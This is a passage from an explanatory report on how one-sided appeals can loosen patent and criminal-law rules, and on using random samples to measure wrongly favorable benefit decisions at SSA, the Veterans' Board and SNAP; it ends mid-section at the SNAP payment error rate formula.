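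Nobody appeals a grant, but the patent may still reach the court later if its owner sues a competitor for infringement and the competitor argues that the patent is invalid. This takes years and happens to few patents. Masur cites a finding that courts decide the typical patent suit 8.6 years after the grant. In 2010 the office granted more than 1,100 patents for every patent case that the Federal Circuit decided on the merits on appeal from the trial courts. The office is not a party to these suits, and the managers responsible for the grant have usually left by then.

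Refusals can hurt the office much sooner. It pays its costs out of applicants' fees, so even an appeal that it wins takes money from other work, and a reversal damages its managers' reputations. The managers have little reason to resist the court, in Masur's view, because the court wrote the rules and presidents do not seem to choose the office's directors for their opinions on patent law. The office therefore applies a looser standard than the court's and grants anything the court might plausibly allow. It does not grant everything, because Congress, the president and the industry would object.

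As a result, nearly all the refusals that applicants take to court concern inventions to the right of the court's line. The judges can uphold such a refusal under existing law, which leaves the line where it was. They can grant the patent only by reading the law more generously, and that reading becomes a precedent. The office then moves its own line further right to avoid being reversed, so the next appeals concern inventions even further to the right.

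Judges sometimes grant a patent that existing law rules out, either by mistake or because of who happens to be on the panel. Three judges hear a typical appeal, and judges' views differ widely. In one count that Masur cites, the share of votes for upholding a patent ranged from 33% for one Federal Circuit judge to 76% for another.

Suppose a court has twelve judges. Four would allow more than current law does, four would allow less, and four agree with it. Of the 220 possible panels of three, 52 (24%) have a generous majority and another 52 have a strict one. If 100 refused applicants appeal, all with inventions just past the legal limit, about 24 will go before a generous panel, which might widen the law. Another 24 will go before a strict panel, which can turn them down without narrowing the law. If 50 of the 100 appeals came instead from competitors objecting to grants just inside the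 limit, the same judges would have about 12 chances to widen the law and 12 to narrow it.

The drift slows as the law approaches the views of the most generous judges. When only two of the twelve judges would widen the law further, 5% of panels have a majority for doing so, and when only one would, no panel does. Mistakes aside, the law stops at the view of the second most generous judge, not the middle one. The full court could narrow it again, but it rarely sits together. Masur counts 44 such cases in the court's first 29 years.

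The argument assumes that the office's managers pursue their own organization's interests, that the judges disagree about what deserves a patent, and that only refused applicants can appeal. It does not need to assume that the court favors patents on average or that industry has captured the court, although Masur accepts that either might also contribute.

### Signs that the office grants too readily

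The Federal Circuit's reversal rate has been about 15% since 1982, compared with about 20% for civil appeals in general. From 1997 to 2010, it was only 11.8%. Masur considers these low rates consistent with a patent office that refuses only the least promising applications. But reversal rates are weak evidence, because accurate decisions or many poor appeals would also lower them.

His history of business-method patents is more informative. In the early 1990s the office began to grant patents on ways of doing business, including a life insurance method and a retail checkout process, before either the Supreme Court or the Federal Circuit had approved such patents. The Federal Circuit first did so in 1998. In 2008 it rejected a patent on a method of hedging against price changes, holding that a process must be tied to a particular machine or transform something physical. It left open whether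 an ordinary computer counted as a particular machine. The office at first decided that it did not and refused several applications, but in July 2009 it accepted a "computerized method" of improving business performance that needed only a general-purpose computer.

The office resolved its doubts by granting, although no court had told it to. The Supreme Court had agreed a month earlier to review the 2008 decision, and Masur thinks this may have made the office more cautious about refusing.

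The history does not show that appeals by refused applicants led the court to loosen its rules. Ouellette (2011) points out in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?* that the 1998 case came from a dispute between two companies, and that in 2008 the court upheld the office's refusal.

### Counting the court's decisions

Ouellette accepts that the patent office errs toward granting patents, but she disputes the claim that reversals of its refusals then loosen the law. To test that claim, she read every Federal Circuit decision on patentability with a written opinion that she could find from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010, 324 in all.

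| How the case reached the court | Rulings | Patentable | Not patentable | Mixed or sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office refused an application | 60 | 9 | 42 | 9 |
| Office re-examined a granted patent and rejected it | 14 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Infringement suit | 237 | 86 | 89 | 62 |
| Other | 13 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

At most 25 of these rulings could have driven the inflation. In 18 the court overturned a refusal or sent it back, and in seven it did the same after a re-examination. Ouellette read all 25 and found at most minor changes in the law. Many only corrected the office's reading of an earlier document. In the best example of widening, the court ruled that the "normal and intended use" of an article, which matters for design patents, is not limited to its final use. In another case the court did the opposite, raising an objection that the office had not relied on and finding many of the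 claims unpatentable.

Later decisions and commentary also cited these rulings less. The 25 averaged 70 citations each, compared with 149 for the whole set, and the gap remained after Ouellette adjusted for the age of each case. She concedes that infringement cases may attract more citations because they raise more issues.

Masur (2012), in *Inflation Indicators*, replied that his argument predicts few reversals, since the office is trying to avoid them. She had noted that only ten of more than seventy Federal Circuit cases in the patentability section of a leading casebook were reversals of refusals. He answered that this is about 13%, whereas her 25 cases make up less than 8% of her sample, so reversals are overrepresented among the cases that teachers consider important. If the casebook's ten were all outright reversals of refused applications, the fair comparison is with nine cases in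 324, or 3%, which makes his point stronger. Even so, some sixty of the important cases in the casebook reached the court in other ways.

Masur's best reply is that infringement suits can produce many famous precedents without loosening the law, if as many narrow it as widen it. He expects this balance because companies settle the clear cases and litigate the close ones. The outcomes of Ouellette's infringement cases split roughly evenly, which fits that expectation. But a court can uphold a patent without changing the law, and she did not record which rulings widened the law and which narrowed it. Her count therefore shows that reversals of refusals were a small part of the court's work in those years, but not how much of the net change in the law they caused.

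### Software and genes

A study of five scattered years could also miss the decisions that mattered. Rai (2011), in *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?*, instead followed particular lines of cases. According to Masur, she found that reversals of the patent office drove the expansion of patents on software and gene sequences. The Federal Circuit overturned refusals of software patents in 1989 and 1994, and of gene patents in 1993 and 1995.

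This is the pattern patent inflation should produce, but Rai suspected that the office cared more about something other than avoiding reversal, possibly its examiners' workload. An office that feared reversal should have given in after losing once, yet this one went on refusing similar applications. Her histories therefore support Masur's account of the court but undermine his account of the office. Ouellette takes the opposite view on both points.

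Masur answered that two cases in each field do not amount to defiance. The office employs thousands of examiners, who cannot all change course after one ruling, and it had been granting software and gene patents before the decisions that were said to have forced it to. He listed three examples of each, which prove that the office had no blanket policy of refusal. But he gave no grant rates, so the examples do not show how readily it approved such applications.

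Rai also described pressure in the other direction. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, pushed the office to demand stronger evidence that a biotechnology invention was useful, and the office became stricter than the court. Masur accepts the example and says it fits his theory, because managers who care about their reputations will listen to any institution that can damage them. That is reasonable, but it means the theory predicts that an office with one-sided appeals will lean toward granting unless someone with influence objects to its grants.

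### Other explanations for looser patent law

Ouellette suspects that infringement suits loosened the law because of the standard of proof. An examiner refuses a patent if it is more likely than not to be invalid. Once the office grants a patent, a competitor must prove in court by "clear and convincing evidence" that it is invalid. Suppose that means 75% certainty. Companies will settle the clear cases, so the patents that reach court will be about 75% likely to be invalid. The court will uphold roughly half of these, although an examiner applying the ordinary standard should have refused them. If the office and the court then rely on those decisions when they consider new applications, the law will allow more patents than before.

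She found only one case among the 324 in which the court distinguished a precedent because the standard of proof had been different. Masur objects that her account requires judges to apply the higher standard when they decide a case and forget it when they later cite that case. He thinks it more likely that they never took the higher standard seriously. But judges can be inconsistent, and both writers agree that the court cites the two kinds of case interchangeably, as her explanation requires.

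The history before 1982 seems at first to support Ouellette. Until then, a different court heard appeals from patent office refusals but no infringement suits. One-sided appeals should have inflated the law there too, yet complaints about inflation mostly concern its successor. Masur replies that all the earlier court's judges heard every case together, so no applicant could get a favorable panel by chance. His answer is consistent with his original assumptions, and it suggests a safeguard for other systems, which could let small panels decide individual appeals but require a larger body to approve any decision that would change the rules.

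The Supreme Court also changes the scope of patent law, sometimes greatly in a single decision. Ouellette thinks its 1980 decision on a genetically engineered bacterium and its 1981 decision on a physical process controlled by a computer program surely did more to widen patent law than anything Masur describes. In 2007 the Court narrowed the law by making it easier to reject an invention as obvious. Ouellette offers the two earlier cases as evidence against Masur, but both reached the Court by the one-sided route, starting with applicants whom the office had refused. They are therefore at least partly evidence for the broader idea that such appeals widen rules.

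Masur also proposed testing whether rules about what deserves a patent loosen, because refused applicants can appeal over them, while rules that arise only in infringement suits don't drift in either direction. He cited some evidence for this pattern but did not study it systematically. Even a clear result would not settle his argument with Ouellette, because the presumption that a granted patent is valid affects the same rules. Telling the two explanations apart would require sorting the precedents by how each case reached the court and whether it loosened or tightened the rule, which neither of them did.

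### Criminal trials, where the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal

In the United States, the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal because the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offense. This rule determines which mistakes of law an appeals court sees. During a trial, the judge decides questions such as what evidence the jury may hear and how to define the offense, and a mistake can favor either side.

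| The judge's mistake favors | Verdict | Does anyone appeal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecution | Conviction | The defendant can |
| The prosecution | Acquittal | No, the defendant has won |
| The defense | Conviction | No, the prosecution has won |
| The defense | Acquittal | No, the prosecution is not allowed to |

Appeals courts therefore correct mistakes that help the prosecution but seldom see those that help the defense. A trial judge who dislikes being reversed is safer resolving doubtful points for the defendant. The errors that survive are probably evidence wrongly kept from the jury, offenses defined too narrowly and cases wrongly thrown out partway through. In a 1978 case summarized by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, a trial judge excluded evidence because of a mistaken legal theory and then acquitted the defendant. The Supreme Court held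 that the prosecution could not appeal.

According to Masur's summary, Stith (1990) argued in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* that one-sided appeals will mislead judges about what a "typical" case is like. Suppose that juries acquit 30 of 100 defendants and the other 70 appeal. The appeals judges will see only the 70 cases in which a jury found the evidence sufficient. They could easily conclude that prosecutors hardly ever bring a weak case and that a trial judge's mistake hardly ever changes the verdict.

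Such an impression would incline them toward the prosecution. Masur's mechanism would push the other way, since every defendant's appeal is a chance to extend defendants' rights. One-sided appeals could loosen or tighten the rules, depending on which effect is stronger. An agency can at least correct the mistaken impression cheaply by having its appeal reviewers regularly read a random sample of unappealed cases.

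Criminal appeals are also less one-sided than the ban suggests. Steinglass (1998), in *The Justice System in Jeopardy*, explains that prosecutors can appeal rulings that a judge makes before the jury is sworn. *Appeals by the Prosecution*, a nationwide study, found that prosecutors brought 41% of the criminal appeals that state high courts chose to hear and decided on the merits. In the intermediate courts below them, defendants brought far more appeals than prosecutors did. The courts with the most authority over state law thus hear appeals from both sides. Any drift should be greatest on questions that arise only after a trial begins, such as what the judge tells the jury.

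### Counting which way the rules moved

Rules can drift in this way wherever the outcome of one appeal guides later decisions. A benefits office that rewrites its guidance after losing an appeal is at risk, but a bank that settles each complaint separately and never changes its lending manual is not. To check whether appeals have loosened its rules, an organization can list the rule changes that appeals led to and count how many widened what is allowed and how many narrowed it.

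The list should cover a fixed period, perhaps ten years, and include every precedent, guidance note and policy change, since the famous ones may not be typical. It should also include changes the office made to avoid losing an appeal, as the patent office may have done in 2009. For each change, someone records the old rule and the new one. Two people who do not know where the change came from then judge independently whether more or fewer applicants qualify under the new rule. An applicant's win does not count as widening the rule if the reviewer only corrected a misread document.

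The organization should sort changes from other sources in the same way, for comparison. An invented result might look like this:

| Origin of the change | Widened the rules | Narrowed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by refused applicants | 14 | 2 |
| Internal audits | 3 | 5 |
| New legislation | 4 | 4 |

If each change were equally likely to loosen or narrow the rules, appeals would produce a split at least this favorable to applicants only about 0.2% of the time. Here appeals are loosening the rules, and the other sources of change barely offset them. If audits had narrowed the rules 15 times instead of five, the rules as a whole would have stayed roughly where they were, even though appeals would still have loosened them.

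A lopsided count does not prove that the rules are now too loose. They may have been too strict to begin with, or somebody may have loosened them on purpose. Ouellette notes that Congress may have wanted stronger patents when it created the Federal Circuit. The organization therefore needs to compare the new rules with the program's purpose and check whether anyone with the authority to loosen them decided to do so.

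The count also gives a minor clarification the same weight as a landmark ruling. To measure the size of the drift, the organization can have current staff re-decide 200 applications that it refused ten years ago, mixed in with new ones so that staff don't know which are old. If they approve 30 of the 200, while a second group working strictly from the old rulebook approves 10, the difference of 20 is an estimate of how far the standard for approval has moved, including through changes in habit that nobody wrote down.

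## Measuring wrongly favorable decisions by sample

In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that welfare recipients had a right to a hearing before an agency cut off their benefits. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020) explain in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Court assumed agencies would decide more accurately if people had rights like those they have in court. Jerry Mashaw, whose comment on disability claims appears in the first section, argued in 1974 that fair hearings would not be enough. He wrote of "the management side of due process" and urged agencies to adopt a "quality assurance system" as well, according to *System Errors and Due Process*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

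Mashaw also wrote the report supporting ACUS's 1973 recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*. In that recommendation, ACUS asks agencies to measure how accurately, promptly and fairly they decide claims, to evaluate separate parts of the work, such as weighing evidence, and to use the results when they make policy. The draft report that ACUS received in 2021 adds that quality programs may be more useful than occasional appeals for finding out why officials make mistakes.

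Such programs matter most for wrong grants, which hardly anyone appeals.

### From a list of grants to an error rate

The agency begins by listing the grants it wants to measure, for example all new housing benefits awarded in one year. The result will apply only to that list. The agency must also define a wrong grant. An applicant may qualify even though her file lacks a required document, so an agency that counts missing paperwork will report a higher error rate than one that counts only people it should have refused. If an applicant understated her savings, even a careful reviewer who reads only her file will confirm the mistaken grant. Some of the sampled cases therefore need outside checks, such as the field investigations that the 1973 recommendation mentions.

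Next, the agency draws a random sample in which every grant on the list has the same chance of selection. In 2006 the Social Security Administration (SSA) picked cases by the last digits of the claimant's Social Security number. This method is simple, but officials who learn the digits can take extra care with those files. Having a computer pick the cases after officials have decided them is safer.

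A second reviewer then decides each case without seeing the first decision. The agency should mix in some denials, because the review isn't blind if she knows that every file led to a grant. Including denials will also reveal wrongful ones that nobody appealed. If software made the first decision, a person or an independently built system should make the second, because running the same software again would only repeat any mistake.

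SSA's July 2025 instructions tell reviewers of its state offices' decisions to ask whether the evidence supports the first decision. This is quicker than a blind review and avoids replacing one defensible judgment with another. But it lets a doubtful grant stand if the file contains enough to support it, so it will probably find fewer errors.

When the two reviewers disagree, either could be wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Social Security Disability* (2017) that a typical disability claim had a 42% chance of success before a strict judge and an 88% chance before a generous one. Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which decision came first.

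Having a third reviewer check the disagreements matters most when errors are rare. Suppose that 60 of 3,000 sampled grants are wrong, a rate of 2%. The second reviewer catches 54 of them but also mistakenly rejects 3% of the 2,940 correct grants, or 88. She has disagreed with 142 grants, 4.7% of the sample, and most of them were correct. If a third reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, he will confirm about 49 of the 54 real errors and only about three of the 88 false alarms. The estimate falls to 1.7%, much closer to the true rate. In practice, both reviewers are likely to make mistakes on the same difficult files, so more false alarms will remain. The third reviewer should also read a few files on which the first two agreed, to look for errors they both missed.

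### How many cases to check

The size of the sample depends on the error rate the agency expects, p, and the margin it will accept, m:

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²**

The figure 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning that if the agency drew many samples, about 95% of them would give an error rate within the margin of the true rate. To measure a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point, the agency needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 cases. If 60 of them are wrong, the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%, or between 900 and 1,500 wrong grants for an agency that made 60,000.

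A margin of one point would take only about 750 cases, while a quarter of a point would take 12,000. The number of grants the agency makes hardly affects the sample size. For a margin of half a point, the agency would need about 3,010 cases if it made six million grants and 2,870 if it made 60,000.

Much smaller samples can reveal large differences. At the two imaginary agencies in the first section, 1% of A's grants and 10% of B's were wrong, although their appeals records were identical. A sample of 300 grants from each would contain about three errors at A and 30 at B.

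A sample large enough for a whole year may be too small for a month or a single office. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over US veterans' benefits, checks a random sample of its draft decisions. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that the margin of error is five percentage points for a month and about 1.5 for a year. A monthly accuracy rate of 90% could therefore reflect a true rate anywhere from 85% to 95%. Board officials discuss the monthly trends at internal meetings, where they may often be explaining random variation.

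Suppose reviewers check 300 grants and find no errors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for such cases, which is to divide three by the number of cases to get the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Here that limit is 3/300, or 1%. If 1% of all grants were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so a rate much above 1% is unlikely. But if the true rate were 0.5%, the sample would contain no errors 22% of the time, and an agency with 60,000 grants would have made 300 mistakes.

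The rule assumes that reviewers recognize a wrong grant when they see one. If they miss half, the limit rises to 2%.

The limit is also a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a bound out of caution can backfire when it goes into later calculations. A manager who plans for 600 wrong grants may pay for an expensive checking system to find only a few dozen. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample with what she already knows. If last year's sample contained two errors in 600 cases and nothing has changed since, the two years together suggest a rate of about 0.2%.

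### Using the results

The agency then has to tell its officials what the reviewers found. GAO reported in *Social Security* (1989) that SSA had been sampling its judges' disability grants since 1984. These reviews delayed people's benefits, but SSA neither evaluated the findings its analysts submitted nor used them to advise the judges.

Sampling can also reduce the pressure on officials to grant applications. In the example at the end of the second section, where the office checked 1% of grants, an official was safer granting whenever an applicant had more than about a 4% chance of qualifying. Sampling 3,000 of 60,000 grants raises the share checked to 5% and the threshold to about 17%. This works only if a wrong grant found by the sample counts against the official as much as a wrongful denial found through a complaint.

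### What SSA found in 2024

State offices make the first decisions on US disability claims. The law requires the Social Security Administration (SSA) to review at least half of the adult claims that these offices grant, initially or on reconsideration, before it pays them. SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for fiscal 2024.

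| Stage | Number of grants | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Granted by state offices | 691,173 | |
| Checked before payment | 354,496 | 100% |
| Returned to the state office as deficient | 14,616 | 4.1% |
| Expected to change to denials | 5,707 | 1.6% |
| Expected to remain denials after all appeals | 3,143 | 0.9% |

The program cost $74 million, of which $60 million went to the reviews and $14 million to the appeals that followed. SSA estimates the program will save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. Medicare spending accounts for $293 million of those savings. These totals include 3,675 reviews of decisions to continue existing benefits, which changed only 25 of those decisions. Each review cost about $200, and each change that survives appeal should save about $290,000. The estimate does not include any savings from state officials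 doing better work because they know SSA may check it.

Reviews of disability insurance, which people earn by working, saved about $14 for each dollar spent, compared with about $3 for reviews of claims for only the means-tested program.

About 61% of the returned cases should remain grants after the state office corrects them, so a returned case is usually not a wrongly favorable decision. SSA blurs this difference in its summary by reporting that reviewers found "no deficiency" in 98.3% of favorable insurance decisions, even though they found deficiencies in 4.4% of the insurance grants they checked and returned them. The 98.3% matches the share of decisions that did not change.

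### Whether the changed decisions were errors

SSA expects appeals to undo about 45% of the changes. About 2,560 people will have won benefits, lost them on review before receiving a payment, and won them back on appeal.

This doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong 45% of the time. A claimant may bring new medical evidence to the appeal or become sicker while waiting for it. She may also get a generous judge, in which case the mistake may be the judge's.

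The other 55% are not all confirmed errors either, because some people who lose their grants will not appeal. If 70% appeal, they would have to win 64% of the time for appeals to undo 45% of all the changes. Nobody would have tested the remaining 30% of changes, and some of those people might have won too.

SSA used to single out judges who granted benefits unusually often and review their grants, but it later switched to random samples. In fiscal 1985, the year after the switch, analysts reviewed 6,000 grants by judges, and SSA sent 91% on for payment. According to GAO, federal courts upheld only 12 of the 136 reversals that claimants challenged. People with strong cases were probably more likely to sue, so the courts might have upheld a larger share of the other reversals. Still, SSA would have overstated the number of wrong grants it found if it had counted every reversal as a proven error.

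SSA changed 1.6% of the grants it checked and expects 0.9% to remain denials after appeal. Neither figure is the share of grants that were wrong. To estimate that share, SSA could give a random sample of the changed cases to an independent panel, which would see each file as it stood when the state office decided. If the panel sided with the state office in 30% of those cases, the reviewers would have been mistaken in roughly that share, whatever happened on appeal.

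### Why a targeted sample gives the wrong rate

According to SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), a predictive model identifies the decisions most likely to be incorrect, and SSA samples cases for these reviews from those rather than at random from all grants. This makes sense for a program meant to save money, since a review that finds nothing costs as much as one that finds an error. In 2024 SSA checked 72% of the insurance grants to people who had also claimed the means-tested benefit, but 44% of the other insurance grants. It changed 2.2% of the first group and 1.5% of the second.

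The 1.6% is therefore probably higher than the rate for all grants. The rate across all 691,173 grants would be 0.8% if the half that SSA did not check contained no errors of this kind, and 1.6% if the model had been no better than chance. The true rate of such changes should lie between the two, but the report gives no way of telling where.

Changes in the reported error rate are also hard to interpret when a model chooses which grants to check. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 grants, 2,000 of them wrong, and its model selects half of the grants for checking. In the first year the selected half contains 1,500 of the wrong grants, so reviewers report an error rate of 3%. In the second year the agency makes the same number of mistakes, but a better model selects 1,800 of them, so the reported rate rises to 3.6% even though the agency's decisions are no worse.

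An agency can target its reviews and still measure the overall error rate if it also draws a random sample from the grants its model scores as safe. In the first year above, 2,000 cases from the risky half would contain about 60 errors (3%), and 1,000 from the safe half about 10 (1%). Each half makes up 50% of all grants, so the overall rate is the average, 2%. Pooling the two samples would overstate the rate at 2.3% (70 errors in 3,000 cases), because twice as many cases came from the risky half.

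SSA runs separate quality assurance reviews to measure the accuracy of state offices' decisions. It also targets some denials for review, although the law does not require it to. State offices must correct mistakes found in these denial reviews, but the mistakes do not count against their accuracy scores.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that artificial intelligence tools could let agencies evaluate all their decisions continuously, where staff could otherwise review only a small sample. Such a tool would still make mistakes. If it flagged 4,000 of 60,000 grants, the agency would need people to re-decide a random sample of the flagged cases to estimate how many were wrong, and a random sample of the other 56,000 to estimate how many wrong grants the tool missed.

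### The Appeals Council's random sample

If the state office denies a claim, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an SSA judge. The Appeals Council, the last stage of appeal within SSA, reviews some of the judges' decisions that nobody has appealed. This is own-motion review, meaning that the authority starts it without a request.

SSA's *Own Motion Review* (2016) describes two ways the Appeals Council chooses cases. The Council draws a random sample large enough to give valid results for each region, and separately picks cases with features that make an error more likely. It has 60 days from the judge's decision to begin a review. It can review both favorable and unfavorable decisions, and it generally does not act on errors that did not affect the outcome.

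Unlike the state-level reviews, the random sample can measure how often judges wrongly grant benefits. However, the Council's quality reviews leave out terminally ill claimants and other critical cases, "compassionate allowances", disputes that are not about disability, and files that are not fully electronic. Many of these may be easy grants, so the sample may overstate the error rate for all grants.

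The latest results are hard to find. SSA's *AC Own Motion Percentage of Randomly Sampled Cases* (2020), an entry in the government's data catalog, describes a yearly table of how many sampled favorable decisions the Council acted on, beginning in fiscal 2010. The entry was updated in March 2026 but has no file to download. The table is also missing from SSA's *Public Data Files*, a list of appeals data that runs to September 2026. That list does include the Council's most common reasons for sending cases back and how often it grants claimants' appeals. The public can therefore follow the outcomes of appeals more easily than the results of the sample, which was designed to cover decisions that no one appeals.

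Even the missing table would not give a rate of wrong grants, because it counts the Council's "actions", which include sending a case back to the judge for more work.

SSA used to run another review that came closer to the procedure described above. SSA's *Annual Data for Disability Case Review of Administrative Law Judge Hearing Decisions* covers fiscal 2009 to 2015 and shows how often reviewers agreed with favorable and with unfavorable decisions. Officials told GAO in 2017 that they would resume the review in 2018, but by 2019 SSA was no longer conducting it. Meanwhile, managers assessed individual judges partly by an "agree rate", the share of appealed decisions in which the Appeals Council found no fault. SSA's inspector general found that the rate covered less than a quarter of the judges' cases and did not represent the rest.

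### A review that reported high accuracy and changed nothing

A random sample does not guarantee that a review will do any good. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review". Full-time staff attorneys read the drafts and, if they found a legal error, wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that courts reversed.

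Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. If the reviews worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or courts should have reversed fewer of them. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found no appreciable difference in appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect. The same four researchers reached the same conclusion in a 2020 article (Ames and colleagues, 2020).

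The Board nevertheless reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary by the researchers, the Board had increased its output by 62% in a year, from 52,661 cases to 85,288. David Ames, who ran the quality review office before helping to study it, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number" in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019).

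Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the program's failure was "likely by design". The same attorneys were supposed to find errors and produce a high accuracy rate, but every error they reported lowered it. Ames and colleagues add that the Board used the program to reassure Congress and its other overseers.

GAO found some of the same weaknesses years later. As Curda testified in 2023, reviewers counted only errors that the Board considered "undebatable", and most of the team, as well as its chief, had to agree before reporting one to the judge. In fiscal 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts decided under the Board's newer procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a target of 92%. Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors before sending decisions to veterans. One official calculated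 the accuracy rate, and no one checked the calculation. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined.

Over roughly the same period, the court that hears appeals from the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. This does not prove that the 92% accuracy rate was false, because the two figures cover different cases and use different standards. If veterans appealed 5% of decisions and the court returned 80% of those, it would have returned only 4% of all decisions. In addition, about three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned the Board's explanation of its decision, which can be inadequate even when the outcome is right. The natural experiment is better evidence against the program, because it compares similar cases and judges them by the same standard.

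An agency can build the same test into its own program by randomly dividing the sampled drafts into two halves. Reviewers would check every draft but send their comments to the judge in only one half, except that they would always report errors too serious to let through. Someone outside the review team would then read the final decisions, without knowing which half each came from, and count the remaining errors. This would also show whether feedback reduces wrong grants, which the Board's natural experiment could not do because it measured success by the appeals that veterans brought.

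## Keeping reviews of favorable decisions from causing wrongful denials

An agency that starts checking its grants may make its officials too ready to deny applications. Agencies have budgets to protect, and some already check grants more strictly than the appeals process checks denials. In those agencies, officials already lean toward denial and appeals only partly offset this, so checking more grants would lead them to turn away more people who qualify.

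Prendergast's model, which predicts wrongful denials if checks on grants are heavy enough, can help judge this objection. If both kinds of error carry the same penalty, an official has equal reason to avoid each when the share of grants the agency checks equals the share of wrongful denials that appeals reveal. In the example at the end of the second section, a quarter of wrongly denied people complain. If the agency checked 25% of grants, an official would be safer granting than denying only when an applicant had more than a 50% chance of qualifying. Checking every grant would raise that threshold to 80%, so she would be safer refusing many people who probably qualify.

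The objection fits some parts of SSA better than others. In fiscal 2024 SSA checked about half of the adult disability grants made by state offices, which may well push those offices toward denial. It has checked a much smaller share of the favorable decisions its judges make after hearings. According to SSA's *Administrative Review Process; Identification and Referral of Cases for Quality Review* (1997), a proposed rule, the Appeals Council received 99,735 requests for review in fiscal 1996, mostly from people who had lost. It considered 8,602 cases on its own motion. Almost all of these were favorable decisions, but they made up less than 3% of the favorable decisions at the hearing level.

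### The Bellmon Review

In the early 1980s, SSA checked every grant by some of its judges. The judges' association sued, and a federal district court in Washington described what happened in its ruling, *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984).

In 1980 Congress passed the Bellmon Amendment, which ordered the agency to resume reviewing judges' decisions on its own motion. The Appeals Council had not routinely done this for several years. Members of Congress were concerned that judges overturned so many of the state offices' denials, and that some judges overturned far more than others. A study under the law found that the Council would have changed more of the grants made by judges who granted an above-average share of claims.

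The review began in October 1981. Louis Hays, who ran SSA's hearings office, told the judges that one reason for it was that normally only denials received further review. SSA put 106 judges, about 13% of the total, under review because of their high allowance rates. At first it planned to check every grant by judges who allowed 70% or more of claims. To get off the list, a judge had to go three months in which the Council acted on no more than 5% of her grants. Hays's policy staff called this standard "unrealistic", and no judge got off the list by meeting it. Hays also warned of "other steps" against judges who did not improve, and the judges took this to include dismissal.

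One judge testified that he felt compelled to practice "defensive adjudication". Two judges from Fort Smith, Arkansas, whose office granted about 90% of claims, testified that an official had told them to lower their rates to the national average of 45–55% if they wanted to escape scrutiny. The official said he had only answered a question about the average. He also testified that one of the two judges had admitted not reading the regulations, and the court accepted that SSA was genuinely worried about the quality of that judge's decisions.

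The government denied having any policy of reducing allowances. It wanted consistent and correct decisions, and since high allowance rates went with high error rates, it expected better decisions to mean somewhat fewer allowances. Hays gave these reasons for leaving denials out of the reviews: staff time was limited, claimants already appealed a high proportion of denials, the Council agreed to review fairly few of those, and data from Fort Smith showed that denials were generally correct.

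These are fair reasons to look at grants first, but reviewers learn little from grants about the denials that nobody appeals. At the imaginary agencies A and B, people appeal 2,800 of 40,000 denials, and 3,000 of the other 37,200 are wrong. Fort Smith was also a poor place to look for wrongful denials, because an office that refuses only one claim in ten probably refuses only the weakest. An SSA working group recommended in 1980 that the review include some denials, to avoid biasing the judges. The agency's lawyers later suggested the same, but Hays did not take their advice.

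### What the court decided

SSA had changed the program considerably by the time the court ruled. In April 1982 it stopped choosing judges for review by their allowance rates and began choosing them by how often the Council corrected their grants in a random sample. In mid-1983 it added to the review unappealed denials by judges whose denials the Council often agreed to review. In June 1984 it stopped singling out judges and began reviewing national random samples of both grants and unappealed denials.

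That September, Judge Joyce Hens Green found that targeting judges with high allowance rates had been "of dubious legality" and that SSA had kept an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". She saw no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but she thought, as a matter of common sense, that it "may have influenced some outcomes" in close cases. She also thought the program violated the spirit, if not any specific provision, of the Administrative Procedure Act, which protects the judges' independence. Still, she entered judgment for the government and ordered no changes, because SSA had already shifted its focus.

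The case therefore does not prove that the review caused wrongful denials. According to the district court, allowance rates fell in fiscal 1981, before the review began, and did not fall in fiscal 1982, its first year. The 106 judges may still have become stricter without changing the national rate. SSA could have checked by having someone re-decide a sample of denials from judges just above the 70% cutoff and comparing the results with those for judges just below it, who had similar records but did not get the full review.

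### How the food-aid program counts errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helped 42.4 million Americans buy food in fiscal 2025. State agencies decide who qualifies and for how much, while the federal government pays for the benefits. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, sets out how it measures the states' mistakes. Reviewers work out what a sample of recipient households should have received, and from that they estimate:

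**payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / benefits paid**

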